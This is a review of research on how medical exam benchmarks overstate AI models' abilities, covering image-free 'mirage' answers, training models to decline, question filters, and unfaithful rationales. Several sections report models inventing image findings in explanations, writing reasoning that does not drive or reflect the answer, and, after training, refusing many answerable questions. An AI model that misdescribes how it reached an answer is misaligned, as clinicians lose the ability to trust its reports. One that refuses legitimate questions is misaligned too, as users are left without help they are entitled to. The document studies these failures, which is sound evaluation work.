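| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% | −34.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% | +5.0 |

The preprint does not state how many answers these percentages cover. One answer to each of 40 questions would give multiples of 2.5%, and 83.3% is not one. All ten scores are multiples of 1/120, with GPT-5 getting 100 and then 62 out of 120. Each published example has three replacement images, so the new-image scores probably come from 40 × 3 = 120 answers. To get 120 answers with the original images, the researchers would have needed to run each question three times.

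Gu and colleagues conclude that many models rely on learned links between images and answers instead of interpreting what the image shows. But the scores also show that the models used the new images a good deal. A model that ignored the picture would favour the same answer in all four versions of a question, and that answer can be correct in only one of them. Its accuracies on the four versions could therefore add up to no more than 100%. If each question had three new images, GPT-5's add up to

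83.3% + (3 × 51.7%) = 238%

Even GPT-4o's add up to 162%.

The scores may have fallen because the original images come from a public quiz, and the models may have seen them with their answers during training, which would not help with a new picture. The new pictures may also be harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. The original versions of these 40 questions seem to have been unusually easy for GPT-5, which scored only 66.3% on the 175 questions that need an image, so some fall was likely with any new set of pictures.

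In one published example, the original answer was a Chiari malformation, and the new image was supposed to show a cerebral aneurysm. All five models answered "Paget disease", a bone disorder. If they had been repeating a memorized answer, they would have said Chiari malformation. This suggests a problem with the picture, which may be unclear or may look more like Paget disease.

The wrong answers are more informative than the fall in accuracy, because repeating the original answer is a different mistake from misreading the new image. The three published questions have nine new images in total, so the five models gave 45 answers. Of these, 18 matched the new image, 12 repeated the original answer and 15 named another disease. If the 27 errors had been spread evenly over the four wrong options, about 7 would have repeated the original answer. The models may have favoured the original answer,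 but three hand-picked questions cannot show how strongly. Gu and colleagues do not give this breakdown for all 40 questions or report how doctors did on the new images.

### Blank scans

A simpler test is to replace the image with a blank one. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* describes a test with questions about 3D cancer scans. GPT-5.2 scored 12 to 16 points lower on liver MRI questions when a blank input replaced the scan, but its accuracy on lung CT questions barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest scores with the scans and scored almost as high without them. On one set of lung questions, it scored higher without the scans (73%) than with them (56%).

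Images raise scores on some exams, although until 2024 many studies found that models did no better on medical exams when they received them. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* describes Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, as the first mainstream model whose score on that exam rose significantly with the images.

### Looking for image-free answers inside a model

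A correct answer from a model that has the image does not show whether the model used it. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of image use in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing a reply. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the reply from these numbers.

To train a probe, the researchers needed examples of replies that did and did not depend on the image. They ran each question with and without its image. They labelled the reply "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words both times. If the model replied that it could not answer without the image, they labelled its reply to the version with the image "non-mirage-like". They set aside the unclear cases.

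They also had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. Some rewordings changed the reply's label, which gave pairs of replies about the same image and nearly the same question. A probe trained on these pairs has less opportunity to learn the question's topic instead of the behaviour.

The main results cover two open models, Ovis2.5 2B and Qwen3-VL 32B. The researchers dropped a third, GLM-4.6-flash, because it so rarely responded that it could not answer. For comparison, they trained another classifier only on the words of the replies. Guessing would score about 50%.

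| Question set | Model | Probe on activations | Classifier on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Ovis2.5 2B | 75.0% | 61.9% |
| VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL 32B | 72.0% | 59.1% |
| MedXpertQA | Ovis2.5 2B | 68.0% | 66.7% |
| MedXpertQA | Qwen3-VL 32B | 57.2% | 45.5% |

The activations on VQA-RAD contain information that the words do not. The evidence for this is weaker on MedXpertQA, where the word classifier did almost as well as the probe for Ovis.

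A different probe, which compared the activations with and without the image, reached 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. This score is less impressive because the labels also came from comparing the two runs. When a model outputs a description of an X-ray in one run and a statement that it cannot see one in the other, its activations are bound to differ.

The labels can also count a reply as mirage-like when the model did use the image. Suppose a model correctly sees a pneumothorax on a chest X-ray, but would have guessed pneumothorax in similar words without the X-ray. Its reply would count as mirage-like, because the probes detect only whether a model would have given much the same reply without the image.

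Ben-Levi and colleagues hypothesize that a model answering without the image may either use clues in the text or form a false picture internally and answer from that. On VQA-RAD, Ovis was less confident in the correct answer when given the actual question than when given only "What is the answer?", so text clues seem an unlikely source there. Testing the hypothesis would mean altering the model's activations and checking whether its answers change.

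### Training models to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, tried to change the behaviour itself. They argue that ordinary training never shows a model a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns how to respond to one. Their method first trains the part of the model that connects images to text to tell the right image for a question from wrong ones. It then shows the model each training question in four versions:

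- with the right image, where the model should answer
- with a blank image, where it should decline
- with a wrong image from the same field, such as another chest X-ray, where it should decline
- with a wrong image from a different field, where it should decline

They tested ten open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, training some more than once, for a total of 15 trained versions. The 1,000 test questions cover medical images, documents and video frames. The models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images before training, and to 3% to 18% afterward.

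The averages for four trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL 7B show where the method works:

| Image shown | Response counted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unsupported answer | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong, different field | Unsupported answer | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong, same field | Unsupported answer | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right | Failure to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same field are still the hardest to reject, and it is not always clear that a model should reject them. The question "Is there a pneumothorax?", for example, can be answered from any patient's chest X-ray. Ahmed and colleagues found only 2 cases like this in 3,000 training pairs. But their two human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 replies to same-field images, compared with 13 of 140 replies to blank ones.

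But the models also refuse some questions they could have answered. The version of InternVL3 8B with the lowest rate of unsupported answers, 2.9%, failed to answer 44% of the questions when given the right image, and its accuracy with the right image fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. On an exam that marks refusals as wrong, a model made safer by this training can look less capable.

The models had to see wrong images during training to learn to reject them. When Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B only on right and blank images, it never gave an unsupported answer when the image was blank, but it did so for 92% of the wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image left the overall rate of unsupported answers at 77%. A test that uses only blank images could therefore make a model look much more careful than it is.

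GPT-5.5 judged the replies using captions of the images. When people checked a sample of the replies it had flagged as unsupported, they disagreed with about 40% of the flags, so the true rates of unsupported replies are probably lower than reported, both before and after training.

An alternative to retraining a model is to use a separate program that checks whether the image fits the question. On Qwen2.5-VL 7B, one such program cut unsupported answers to 6%, the same rate as a retrained version, with slightly fewer refusals. But when questions came with the right image, the retrained version answered 45% correctly, compared with 38% when the program was used. In 13 comparisons across the models at equal refusal rates, retraining gave clearly fewer unsupported answers in nine, and the program gave clearly fewer in one.

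### How B-Clean filters a question set

B-Clean, the filter that Asadi and colleagues propose, changes the exam instead of the model. It has three main steps:

1. Ask every model in the comparison each question in mirage mode, without its image.
2. Drop every question that at least one model answers correctly.
3. Ask the models the remaining questions with their images, and compare the scores.

An optional step trains a text-only model to find further patterns, but Asadi and colleagues left it out of their test. They applied the filter to three question sets, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. The filter removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 75% in MMMU-Pro, the general set.

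| Question set | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The only change in ranking was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on two of the three sets. On MedXpertQA-MM, they were 0.4 points apart before the filter and 2 points (about 10 questions) apart after it. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 led by 8 points before the filter and trailed by about 5 questions after it. The loss of that lead is probably more than noise, but both new orders are uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three sets.

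### What the filter removes by luck

B-Clean drops a question after a single correct answer, which may be a lucky guess. Suppose that three models guess independently among five options, on questions with no shortcuts at all. Each has an 80% chance of being wrong, so the share of questions that the filter removes is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.49, or 49%

The 77% removed from MicroVQA is well above this, so it is still evidence that the models could answer some questions without the image, but it does not mean that 77% of the questions contain a shortcut.

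The number of questions the filter removes also depends on how much the models' correct answers overlap. On MicroVQA, the three models answered 44%, 45% and 32% of the questions correctly without images. If their correct answers had been independent of one another, the filter would have removed 79% of the questions, almost exactly the share it did remove. If all three models had gained their extra marks from the same flawed questions, their correct answers would have overlapped more and the filter would have removed fewer questions.

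Adding more models makes the problem worse. With ten models guessing among five options, the filter would remove 89% of a flawless exam. Researchers could reduce the role of luck by asking each question three times, with the options in a new random order each time, and dropping it only if the same model is right every time. With three models guessing, the filter would then remove about 2% of the questions.

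The filter also makes the exam harder. It keeps only the questions that every model answered wrongly without the image, so a larger share of them have text that suggests a wrong answer. This puts a model that relies even partly on the text at a disadvantage. That disadvantage helps explain why the models scored 15% to 23% on MicroVQA with the images, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Scores that low are weak evidence of which model reads images best.

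Filtering also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because models seldom pick the wrong answer that the key marks as correct. If 3% of an exam's questions had wrong keys and filtering kept all of them, they would make up 13% of an exam cut to 23% of its original size.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores can only be used to compare the models that took part in the filtering. To add a new model, researchers have to run the filter again, which can remove more questions and change every model's score.

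### Repairing the wording of image questions

Repairing a flawed question keeps it in the exam. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, searched 7,706 questions from six medical image sets for cues that could give away the answer. The sets include NEJM, JAMA and MedXpertQA-MM. The study, from September 2026, reports on three kinds of cue in the options:

| Cue | Questions repaired | Change in accuracy after repair, in points |
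|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest or most specific | 306 | −6.6 |
| Only the correct option has a detail such as a location or direction | 101 | −4.8 |
| Distractors contain conspicuous words such as "always" or "never" | 101 | −3.5 |

GPT-5.4 proposed the smallest edit that would remove each cue while keeping the image, the stem and the correct answer. Suppose the correct option in the chest question is "right-sided pneumothorax, most likely from a burst air pocket in the lung" and a distractor is just "right-sided pleural effusion". A repair might add "most likely from an infection in the lung" to the distractor. Medical experts judged 142 of 150 sampled repairs valid.

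Seventeen model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and MedGemma, answered each original and repaired question 20 times, so random variation is an unlikely cause of the falls in score. The repaired questions could simply be harder, so Wang and colleagues checked which wrong options the models chose. After the length repairs, models chose the edited distractors 9.5 points more often and the untouched ones 2.9 points less often. If the repairs had only made the questions harder, models would have chosen both kinds more often.

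This is good evidence that option length influences these models, unlike DeepSeek-V3 on the Glianorex exam. However, extra detail can make a distractor more medically plausible, and Wang and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the shift. The losses from the three kinds of repair come to less than half a point when averaged over all 7,706 questions.

The images contain cues too. Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images. Several models' scores fell by 3 to 4 points, while others changed little. But an arrow may be a legitimate part of the question, and a doctor might also miss a small finding without one. In 65 questions, text in the image revealed the answer or narrowed it down.

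### A subset with scores below chance

Wang and colleagues then built MedQA-MM, a set of 1,000 questions selected from 4,432 in three of the collections. They scored the candidates for difficulty and for dependence on the image, and filtered out or repaired questions with shortcuts. The table compares average accuracy on the six original sets and on the new one:

| What the models saw | Six original sets | MedQA-MM |
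|---|---|---|
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |
| Stem and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Stem, image and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |

On the original sets, adding the stem to the options helped much more than adding the image did. On MedQA-MM, the stem no longer helped, but the 5.2% score is suspiciously low. Most questions have about five options, so chance is around 20%, and removing cues can lower a score to chance but not far below it.

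The most likely explanation is how the questions were selected. As with B-Clean, choosing questions that models get wrong without the image favours questions whose text suggests a wrong answer. This would also explain why the models did slightly worse with the stem and image than with the image alone. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed 300 errors and judged that the stem had contributed to 32 of them. The 5.2% result therefore does not show that the shortcuts are gone, because a model that makes different mistakes could score higher from the text.

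Some of the remaining questions are probably faulty. When Wang and colleagues sorted 70 errors by their main cause, 29 came from problems with the question or its data, 21 from faulty reasoning and 15 from misreading the image. They do not extend these proportions to the whole set, but a filter that keeps the questions models get wrong would tend to keep faulty ones too.

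## Correct answers with flawed explanations

A model can choose the right option and explain it badly. Exam scores don't measure the explanation, or rationale, but users may read it to decide whether to trust the answer. A sensible-sounding rationale shows that the model used medical knowledge rather than a shortcut only if it is medically correct and, separately, faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the answer.

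### Incorrect and unfaithful explanations

Suppose a model answers "pneumothorax" to the chest question and gives this rationale:

> The right lung is inflamed. Inflammation silences the breath sounds and makes the chest sound hollow, so this is a pneumothorax.

The answer is correct, but the explanation is medically wrong because the hollow sound comes from trapped air, not inflammation. The explanation could still be faithful if the model had learned and used this false link.

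Another model gives the same answer with a better rationale:

> The breath sounds are absent and the chest sounds hollow, so air has collected around the right lung. This is a pneumothorax.

Every statement here is true, but the rationale would be unfaithful if the model had reproduced the answer from its training data and would have chosen "pneumothorax" even if the chest had sounded dull. In that case, the hollow sound did not affect the answer.

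A doctor can tell from reading a rationale whether it is correct, but not whether it is faithful, because a model that did use the hollow sound could write the same words. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the question or the rationale and see whether the answer changes.

In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) make a related distinction between a "reasoning outcome", the conclusion reached, and "reasoning behaviour", the flow of logic that leads to it. They argue that work on medical models has concentrated on outcomes and neglected behaviour.

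### GPT-4 with vision on a medical picture quiz

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, counted the correct answers that came with flawed rationales. (This is a different Jin from the one who introduced MedQA.) In October 2023 and March 2024, they tested GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, on 207 questions from the Image Challenge, a public quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

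The prompt required a rationale in three sections: a description of the image, the relevant medical knowledge, and step-by-step reasoning to an answer. Nine physicians, each working in their own specialty, rated every section as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They could see the journal's answer and explanation while rating.

GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly. The physicians scored 77.8% without looking anything up, which is not a significant difference. GPT-4V's percentage corresponds to 169 correct answers, and 60 of those had a flaw somewhere in the rationale:

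| Part of the rationale | Flawed, out of 169 correct answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | 46 | 27.2% |
| Medical knowledge | 15 | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21 | 12.4% |
| At least one of these | 60 | 35.5% |

In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed a severe form of syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause. In another, it chose the right answer without giving a sound reason to rule out a similar eye condition.

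The 35.5% probably includes some minor flaws. The physicians could rate a description "partially correct" for missing a small detail, and the prompt had told GPT-4V to be concise. If those ratings count as flaws, the figure is higher than the share of correct answers whose explanations were medically wrong.

The physicians' judgement also varied. When a second group rated the 34 internal medicine questions, agreement was lowest on the image descriptions (a kappa of 0.47) and highest on the reasoning (0.70). The physicians also found most of the flaws in the image descriptions. Across the nine specialties, physicians who answered more questions correctly tended to find more flaws, so those with lower scores may have missed some.

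### Invented findings in newer models' explanations

When Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on image questions, they also examined rationales. In some of their examples, the model answers correctly but describes features that the image does not contain. In the chest question, a model making this error might report a broken rib that isn't on the X-ray, then correctly diagnose a pneumothorax. This differs from describing an image the model never received, because here the model had the image.

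In other examples, the model misreads the image at the start and bases the rest of its reasoning on the mistake. Some rationales describe the image region by region without getting closer to the answer.

In June 2026, Topol listed faulty reasoning first among the study's results. The audit's selected examples show that models from 2025 could still support correct answers with invented findings. Because the audit gives no rate, it can't show whether they did so more or less often than GPT-4V.

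Gu and colleagues also compared asking the models for only an answer with asking them to think step by step first. The step-by-step prompt lowered accuracy on the NEJM and VQA-RAD questions for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. The researchers suggest that o4-mini benefits more from writing down its steps because it is a smaller model.

This is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems, because GPT-5 and o3 reason privately before they reply, whichever prompt they receive. For these models, the comparison measures the effect of asking for additional written reasoning, not how much the private reasoning helps.

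### Scoring explanations against an expert's steps

Reading rationales one by one is slow. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the work with MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult questions from ten public collections, including MedQA and MedMCQA. Ten medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps for each question.

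For the chest question, an expert might list four steps:

1. The absent breath sounds place the problem on the right side of the chest.
2. The hollow sound points to air and not fluid.
3. Without fever or cough, pneumonia is unlikely.
4. Sudden pain and breathlessness in a young man fit a pneumothorax.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges whether the rationale supports each step. The score is the fraction of steps supported, so a rationale that leaves out the point about fever scores 3/4, or 0.75.

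Medical experts also graded the rationales of the same twelve models. The automatic scores ranked the models in nearly the same order, and scoring took 52 minutes on average, compared with about 62 hours for the experts. When GPT-4o-mini graded without the experts' steps, its scores barely correlated with the experts' scores (0.01 to 0.27, compared with 0.68 to 0.87 with the steps). A language model may therefore be a poor judge of a medical rationale when it is simply asked whether the rationale looks sound.

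The models with the best rationales were not always the most accurate. By the experts' grading, MedGemma 27B covered the most reasoning steps, 76% on average, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 had the highest accuracy, 69.2%, but a lower reasoning score than MedGemma. Zhou and colleagues explain that wrong answers can come with partly valid reasoning, and right answers with flawed reasoning.

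The scoring method may explain some of the mismatch, because it counts the steps a rationale covers and does not subtract points for errors. A rationale could include all four chest steps, add that a pneumothorax is a kind of infection, and still score 1. This favors long rationales that mention everything. In one published case, GPT-4o-mini gave a model credit for an idea the model had raised and then rejected. o3 may also have lost points because its private reasoning was not available for grading.

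Zhou and colleagues also estimated that MedGemma 27B had seen about 25% of the questions in training. On 200 questions with no sign of such contamination, its accuracy was notably lower, but its reasoning score hardly changed. This fits the idea that a model can memorize an answer without memorizing why it is right.

### Unrelated references in 2025 and 2026

MedThink-Bench's average scores don't reveal how many correct answers had a flawed rationale, so they can't update the 35.5% found for GPT-4V. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, provide newer figures for a different flaw, which is citing literature that has nothing to do with the case. They gave two models 162 patient cases and asked for a diagnosis, an explanation and references:

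| Model | Tested | Correct diagnoses | References per case | Unrelated references per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | March 2025 | 80.9% | 18.7 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | February 2026 | 88.9% | 22.5 | 1.9 |

About 28% of DeepSeek R1's references were unrelated to the case, compared with 8% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Both models ran on Perplexity, an AI search service, and changes to its search between the two tests could account for part of the improvement.

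An unrelated reference is a flaw in the supporting evidence, but the reasoning may still be sound. Bajwa and colleagues classified reasoning errors only in responses with a wrong answer, so their results can't be compared with the GPT-4V figure. Their results also don't cover the strongest models of December 2026.

### Editing a model's written reasoning

All of these studies test whether rationales are correct. In an August 2026 audit, Xu and colleagues tested whether rationales are faithful. The audit's option-shuffle result may contain a scoring error, but the tests described here kept the options in their original order.

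Researchers asked 14 models to reason step by step through 200 questions from each of four sets, including MedQA and MedMCQA. They then removed the final answer from each model's written reasoning, edited the rest, and had the model continue from the edited text. If a model depended on its written reasoning, damaging the text should have changed some of its answers.

The main comparison averages five kinds of edit:

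- cutting the reasoning off halfway
- deleting one step
- changing a number
- inserting an irrelevant sentence
- swapping two neighbouring steps

Accuracy hardly moved. It changed by less than two points for 12 of the 14 models, including all three commercial ones:

| Model | Accuracy, original reasoning | Accuracy, edited reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% | 82% |
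| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 78% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 55% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 50% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 50% | 46% |

OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, lost the most. Its written reasoning is usually only about 20 words, so an edit can destroy most of it.

Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change, as in the reordering tests. Xu and colleagues also report how often the answer changed after edits that should matter, although this figure combines edits to the reasoning with edits to the question. It was 10% for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, 5% for GPT-4o-mini, and between 1% and 44% for the open models.

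### What an unchanged answer can prove

If a model gives the same answer after half of its written reasoning is removed, it evidently did not need those exact words. It may still have reasoned, because it had the question throughout and could have worked out the answer again, either in its internal computation or in the text it wrote after the cut.

Some of the edits were also too mild to reveal much. The number edit changes a number chosen at random, which could be the "2" in "Step 2". The irrelevant sentences include a reminder that the order of operations applies, which a sensible reader would ignore. Edits like these should not change the answer, even if the model relies heavily on its reasoning.

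An edit to the reasoning could also leave its conclusion in place. In one published example, the reasoning contains the sentence "Acetazolamide is the correct answer" before the final answer line. If the edit leaves that sentence in, the model can repeat it, and the answer would then stay the same *because* the model relied on the text.

A more demanding test would replace the reasoning with a coherent argument for a wrong option. If the model still gave its original answer, that would be much stronger evidence that the text has no influence.

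Xu and colleagues also compared accuracy with and without step-by-step reasoning in nine open models. Answering directly was better by a median of 0.4 points, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 points lower when it wrote out its reasoning. This suggests that written reasoning added little for these models, but all nine date from 2024 or earlier. In Hong and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant remarks, Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size to Llama 3.1 8B, scored 14 points higher on MedQA when it reasoned first. Results for older small models may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

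The paper's title calls the reasoning "decorative". Xu and colleagues mean that the text does not drive the final answer. They treat this as a weaker charge than unfaithfulness, which also requires the text to misdescribe what did drive the answer. Their edits can support the claim that the reasoning is decorative, but not that it is unfaithful.

### Reasoning that ignores a changed question

Xu and colleagues also changed the question and checked whether the new reasoning reflected the change. They altered the patient's age or sex, reversed a phrase such as "presents with", or swapped a word such as "mild" for "severe".

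When asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the question was about *chronic* mountain sickness instead, the model wrote about the acute form again and gave the same answer.

The headline result covers 10,615 such edits across the 11 open models. In 72.9% of cases, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same. The reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. The rates differed widely between models:

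| Model | New detail not mentioned, same answer |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small distilled version | 50.9% |
| Meditron-7B | 25.6% |

A low rate is not necessarily a good sign. Meditron-7B had the lowest rate because it often changed its answer without mentioning the edit, which is harder to defend than keeping the answer.

Most of the unchanged answers are not mistakes, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in nearly all of them. The evidence against the models is therefore that their explanations don't mention the edited detail, but a good explanation can leave out a detail that makes no difference. A doctor explaining the pneumothorax wouldn't need to mention the man's age, whether he was 24 or 75. The 10.5% figure would be more informative alongside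 a count of how often the original reasoning mentioned the original detail.

The mountain sickness example is more convincing because the model restated a fact that the question no longer contained. A reader who checked the rationale against the question would see that the rationale was for a different question.

All 11 models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. Xu and colleagues could not run this test on the three commercial models because they had not saved those models' written reasoning.

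### Doctors also explain their answers afterwards

One could reply that doctors do the same thing. An experienced dermatologist may recognise a rash at a glance and think of the reasons only when a student asks. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, summarise research describing two modes of clinical thinking: fast pattern recognition and slower analysis. Doctors switch between them depending on their experience and the difficulty of the case.

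An answer is not a guess just because the explanation was written afterwards. A doctor who recognises a pneumothorax from a hollow-sounding chest is using medical skill, even if they never spell out the steps. If a model does the same, it has not used a shortcut, and it would be unfair to require its explanation to record how it computed the answer.

But a model might instead recognise the list of options, or a question it saw in training, and then write the same textbook explanation as a model that recognised the disease. A tester can distinguish these cases by changing "hollow" to "dull", but not by reading the explanation.

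Doctors can also slow down when a detail doesn't fit. A doctor who noticed the word "chronic" would stop to consider whether the usual drug still applied. Llama 3.1 8B wrote out several steps, which looks like slow thinking, but it missed the word "chronic".

Jin and colleagues did not rate the physicians' own explanations, though they planned to do that later. There is therefore no human figure to compare with GPT-4V's 35.5%, and some doctors who chose the right answer would surely have misdescribed an image too.

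### When a flawed explanation matters to a clinician

A wrong rationale for a right answer does no harm if a clinician uses only the answer, but it can if other decisions depend on the rationale. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses a pneumothorax from an X-ray but describes a large one as small. An exam that scores only the diagnosis would give the model full marks. But doctors often just observe a small pneumothorax, while a large one may need a drain, so a clinician who relied on the description could choose the wrong treatment.

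Clinicians may also use the rationale to check the answer. Sim and Chen argue that seeing a model's reasoning helps doctors resolve disagreements between its advice and their own judgement. This can work even with an unfaithful rationale, as long as the clinician checks its statements against the patient. If the model writes that the chest sounds hollow, the doctor can tap the chest to find out if that is true, whether or not the model used that finding to reach its answer.

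A mostly correct rationale can still lead to a wrong answer. DeepSeek R1 got 93 of 100 MedQA questions right in Moëll and colleagues' study, and a clinician analysed the seven errors. In one, the model recognised a blocked artery in a limb, its likely cause and the urgency of the case. But it chose surgery as the next step, when the correct answer was heparin, a drug that stops clots from growing. A reader persuaded by the correct parts of the reasoning could easily have accepted the wrong treatment.

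Long reasoning may be a useful warning sign of a wrong answer. Moëll and colleagues and Bajwa and colleagues both found that wrong answers tended to come with longer reasoning. Harder questions probably lead to both errors and longer reasoning, and seven errors are too few to set a reliable cut-off. Still, a clinician could reasonably take extra care when the reasoning is unusually long.

Faithfulness matters most when a clinician uses the rationale to predict what the model will do with other patients. If the rationale cites a patient's fever and blood pressure, the clinician will expect the same advice for anyone with the same signs. Xu and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge 75 answers that had changed after an edit to the question. Both considered 10 of the changes harmful. In one such case, a patient seemed to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model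 stopped treating the case as urgent after an edit to the patient's age or sex. A clinician who had read a rationale that mentioned only the fever and blood pressure would not expect this change.

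## The same changes given to human test-takers

Giving the altered questions to doctors or medical students helps show whether a model's score fell because the model had relied on a shortcut or because the new questions are harder for everyone. If people lose as many points as models, the drop does not by itself show that models lack medical reasoning.

Education researchers tried some of these changes on students decades before language models existed. They mostly used different questions from the AI studies, and some of their questions were not about medicine, so comparisons with models are rough.

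### Students also do better with options

Educators use the term "cueing effect" for the help that people get from printed options. Schuwirth and colleagues compared matched questions with and without options and found that the versions with options were modestly but consistently easier. *Assessment of higher order cognitive skills in undergraduate education* (2007) cites an 11-point advantage.

The strongest evidence comes from a study by the National Board of Medical Examiners, a US testing organisation, titled *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* (Mee, Pandian and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 100 questions from the US licensing exam and made a second version of each without answer options. They added both versions to an internal medicine exam that typically counted towards students' grades. Each student got two randomly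 assigned questions with options and two different ones without. About 176 students answered each short-answer question.

Three physicians then rejected 29 of the 100 questions as too ambiguous to grade without the answer options. On the other 71, students averaged 80% with the options and 65% without them.

Blind guessing explains little of the 15 points. Students who guessed blindly would have spread their answers over all the options, but the least popular wrong option attracted only 1% of answers on average. Most of the 15 points therefore probably came from students recognising the correct answer or using partial knowledge to rule out wrong ones, as many of the models seem to do.

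The twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison lost 31.3 points, about twice as much, but that experiment kept every question, including some that nobody could answer without options. Suppose the students would have scored 80% with options on the 29 rejected questions too, but only 18% without them. Their short-answer average over all 100 would be

(0.71 × 65%) + (0.29 × 18%) = 51%

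That is a fall of 29 points, the same as the models' average fall on MedQA. The 18% is hypothetical, but it shows that the choice of questions could account for the whole difference between students and models.

One of the 71 questions asked for the next step in diagnosis, and the correct answer was "No further testing is indicated". The question became very hard without the options, and Mee and colleagues suggest that students assumed the examiners wanted a test. The "Reassurance" question about the newborn's foot has the same problem when NOTA replaces that option, because the reader no longer sees doing nothing listed as a possible answer.

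Options can also mislead people, as they sometimes misled GPT-4. Thirteen of the 71 questions were easier without them.

Random assignment matters because people remember questions. *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* (2023) counted how often medical students got a question right with options but wrong without them. This happened on about 20% of questions when students saw the short-answer version first, but on 4% to 8% when they saw the options first, presumably because they remembered the answer from the list. A model can take both versions in separate conversations without this problem if it keeps no memory between them.

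### Why exam guides warn against NOTA

Guides for exam writers often advise against "none of the above" (NOTA), mainly because a candidate can choose it for the wrong reason. In *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*, Pachai quotes a 1994 objection that NOTA "rewards examinees with serious knowledge deficiencies or misinformation".

*A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* (2010) adds that "none of the above" causes trouble when a question calls for judgement, because the candidate has to compare each option with every answer the examiner might have left off the list. Many treatment questions are of this kind.

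Advice on using "none of the above" (NOTA) as an answer option varies. In a review that Pachai cites, 48% of textbook authors said to avoid it. But the 19 question-writing rules that Balepur and colleagues built into BenchMarker include one against it, so replacing the correct answer with NOTA makes a sound question flawed under those rules.

### How people score on NOTA questions

In *A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests*, Pachai, DiBattista and Kim (2015) tested "none of the above" (NOTA) on exams in an introductory psychology course with about 3,000 students a year. Each of five questions appeared in five versions: unchanged, with NOTA as the correct answer, and with NOTA in place of each distractor in turn. Students did significantly worse when NOTA was the correct answer, and the paper reports that earlier studies commonly found the same. NOTA was less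 effective as a distractor than a good ordinary one.

*None of the Above, Less of the Right*, from July 2025, describes "parallel patterns" between people and language models. Tam, Wu and colleagues tested 28 models on MMLU but no people. Their human figures come from a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues, with different questions:

| Test-takers | Ordinary questions | NOTA as the key | Fall in points |
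|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2014 experiment | 61.4% | 41.8% | 19.6 |
| 28 models, average | 73.8% | 35.0% | 38.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8% | 65.7% | 25.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80.2% | 20.6% | 59.6 |

The students and the models both did worse, and the models lost about twice as many points on average. The table cannot show how much of the extra loss is specific to models, because the two groups answered different questions and the students started from a lower score. The six models in Bedi and colleagues' medical test lost about 27 points on average, closer to the students' loss.

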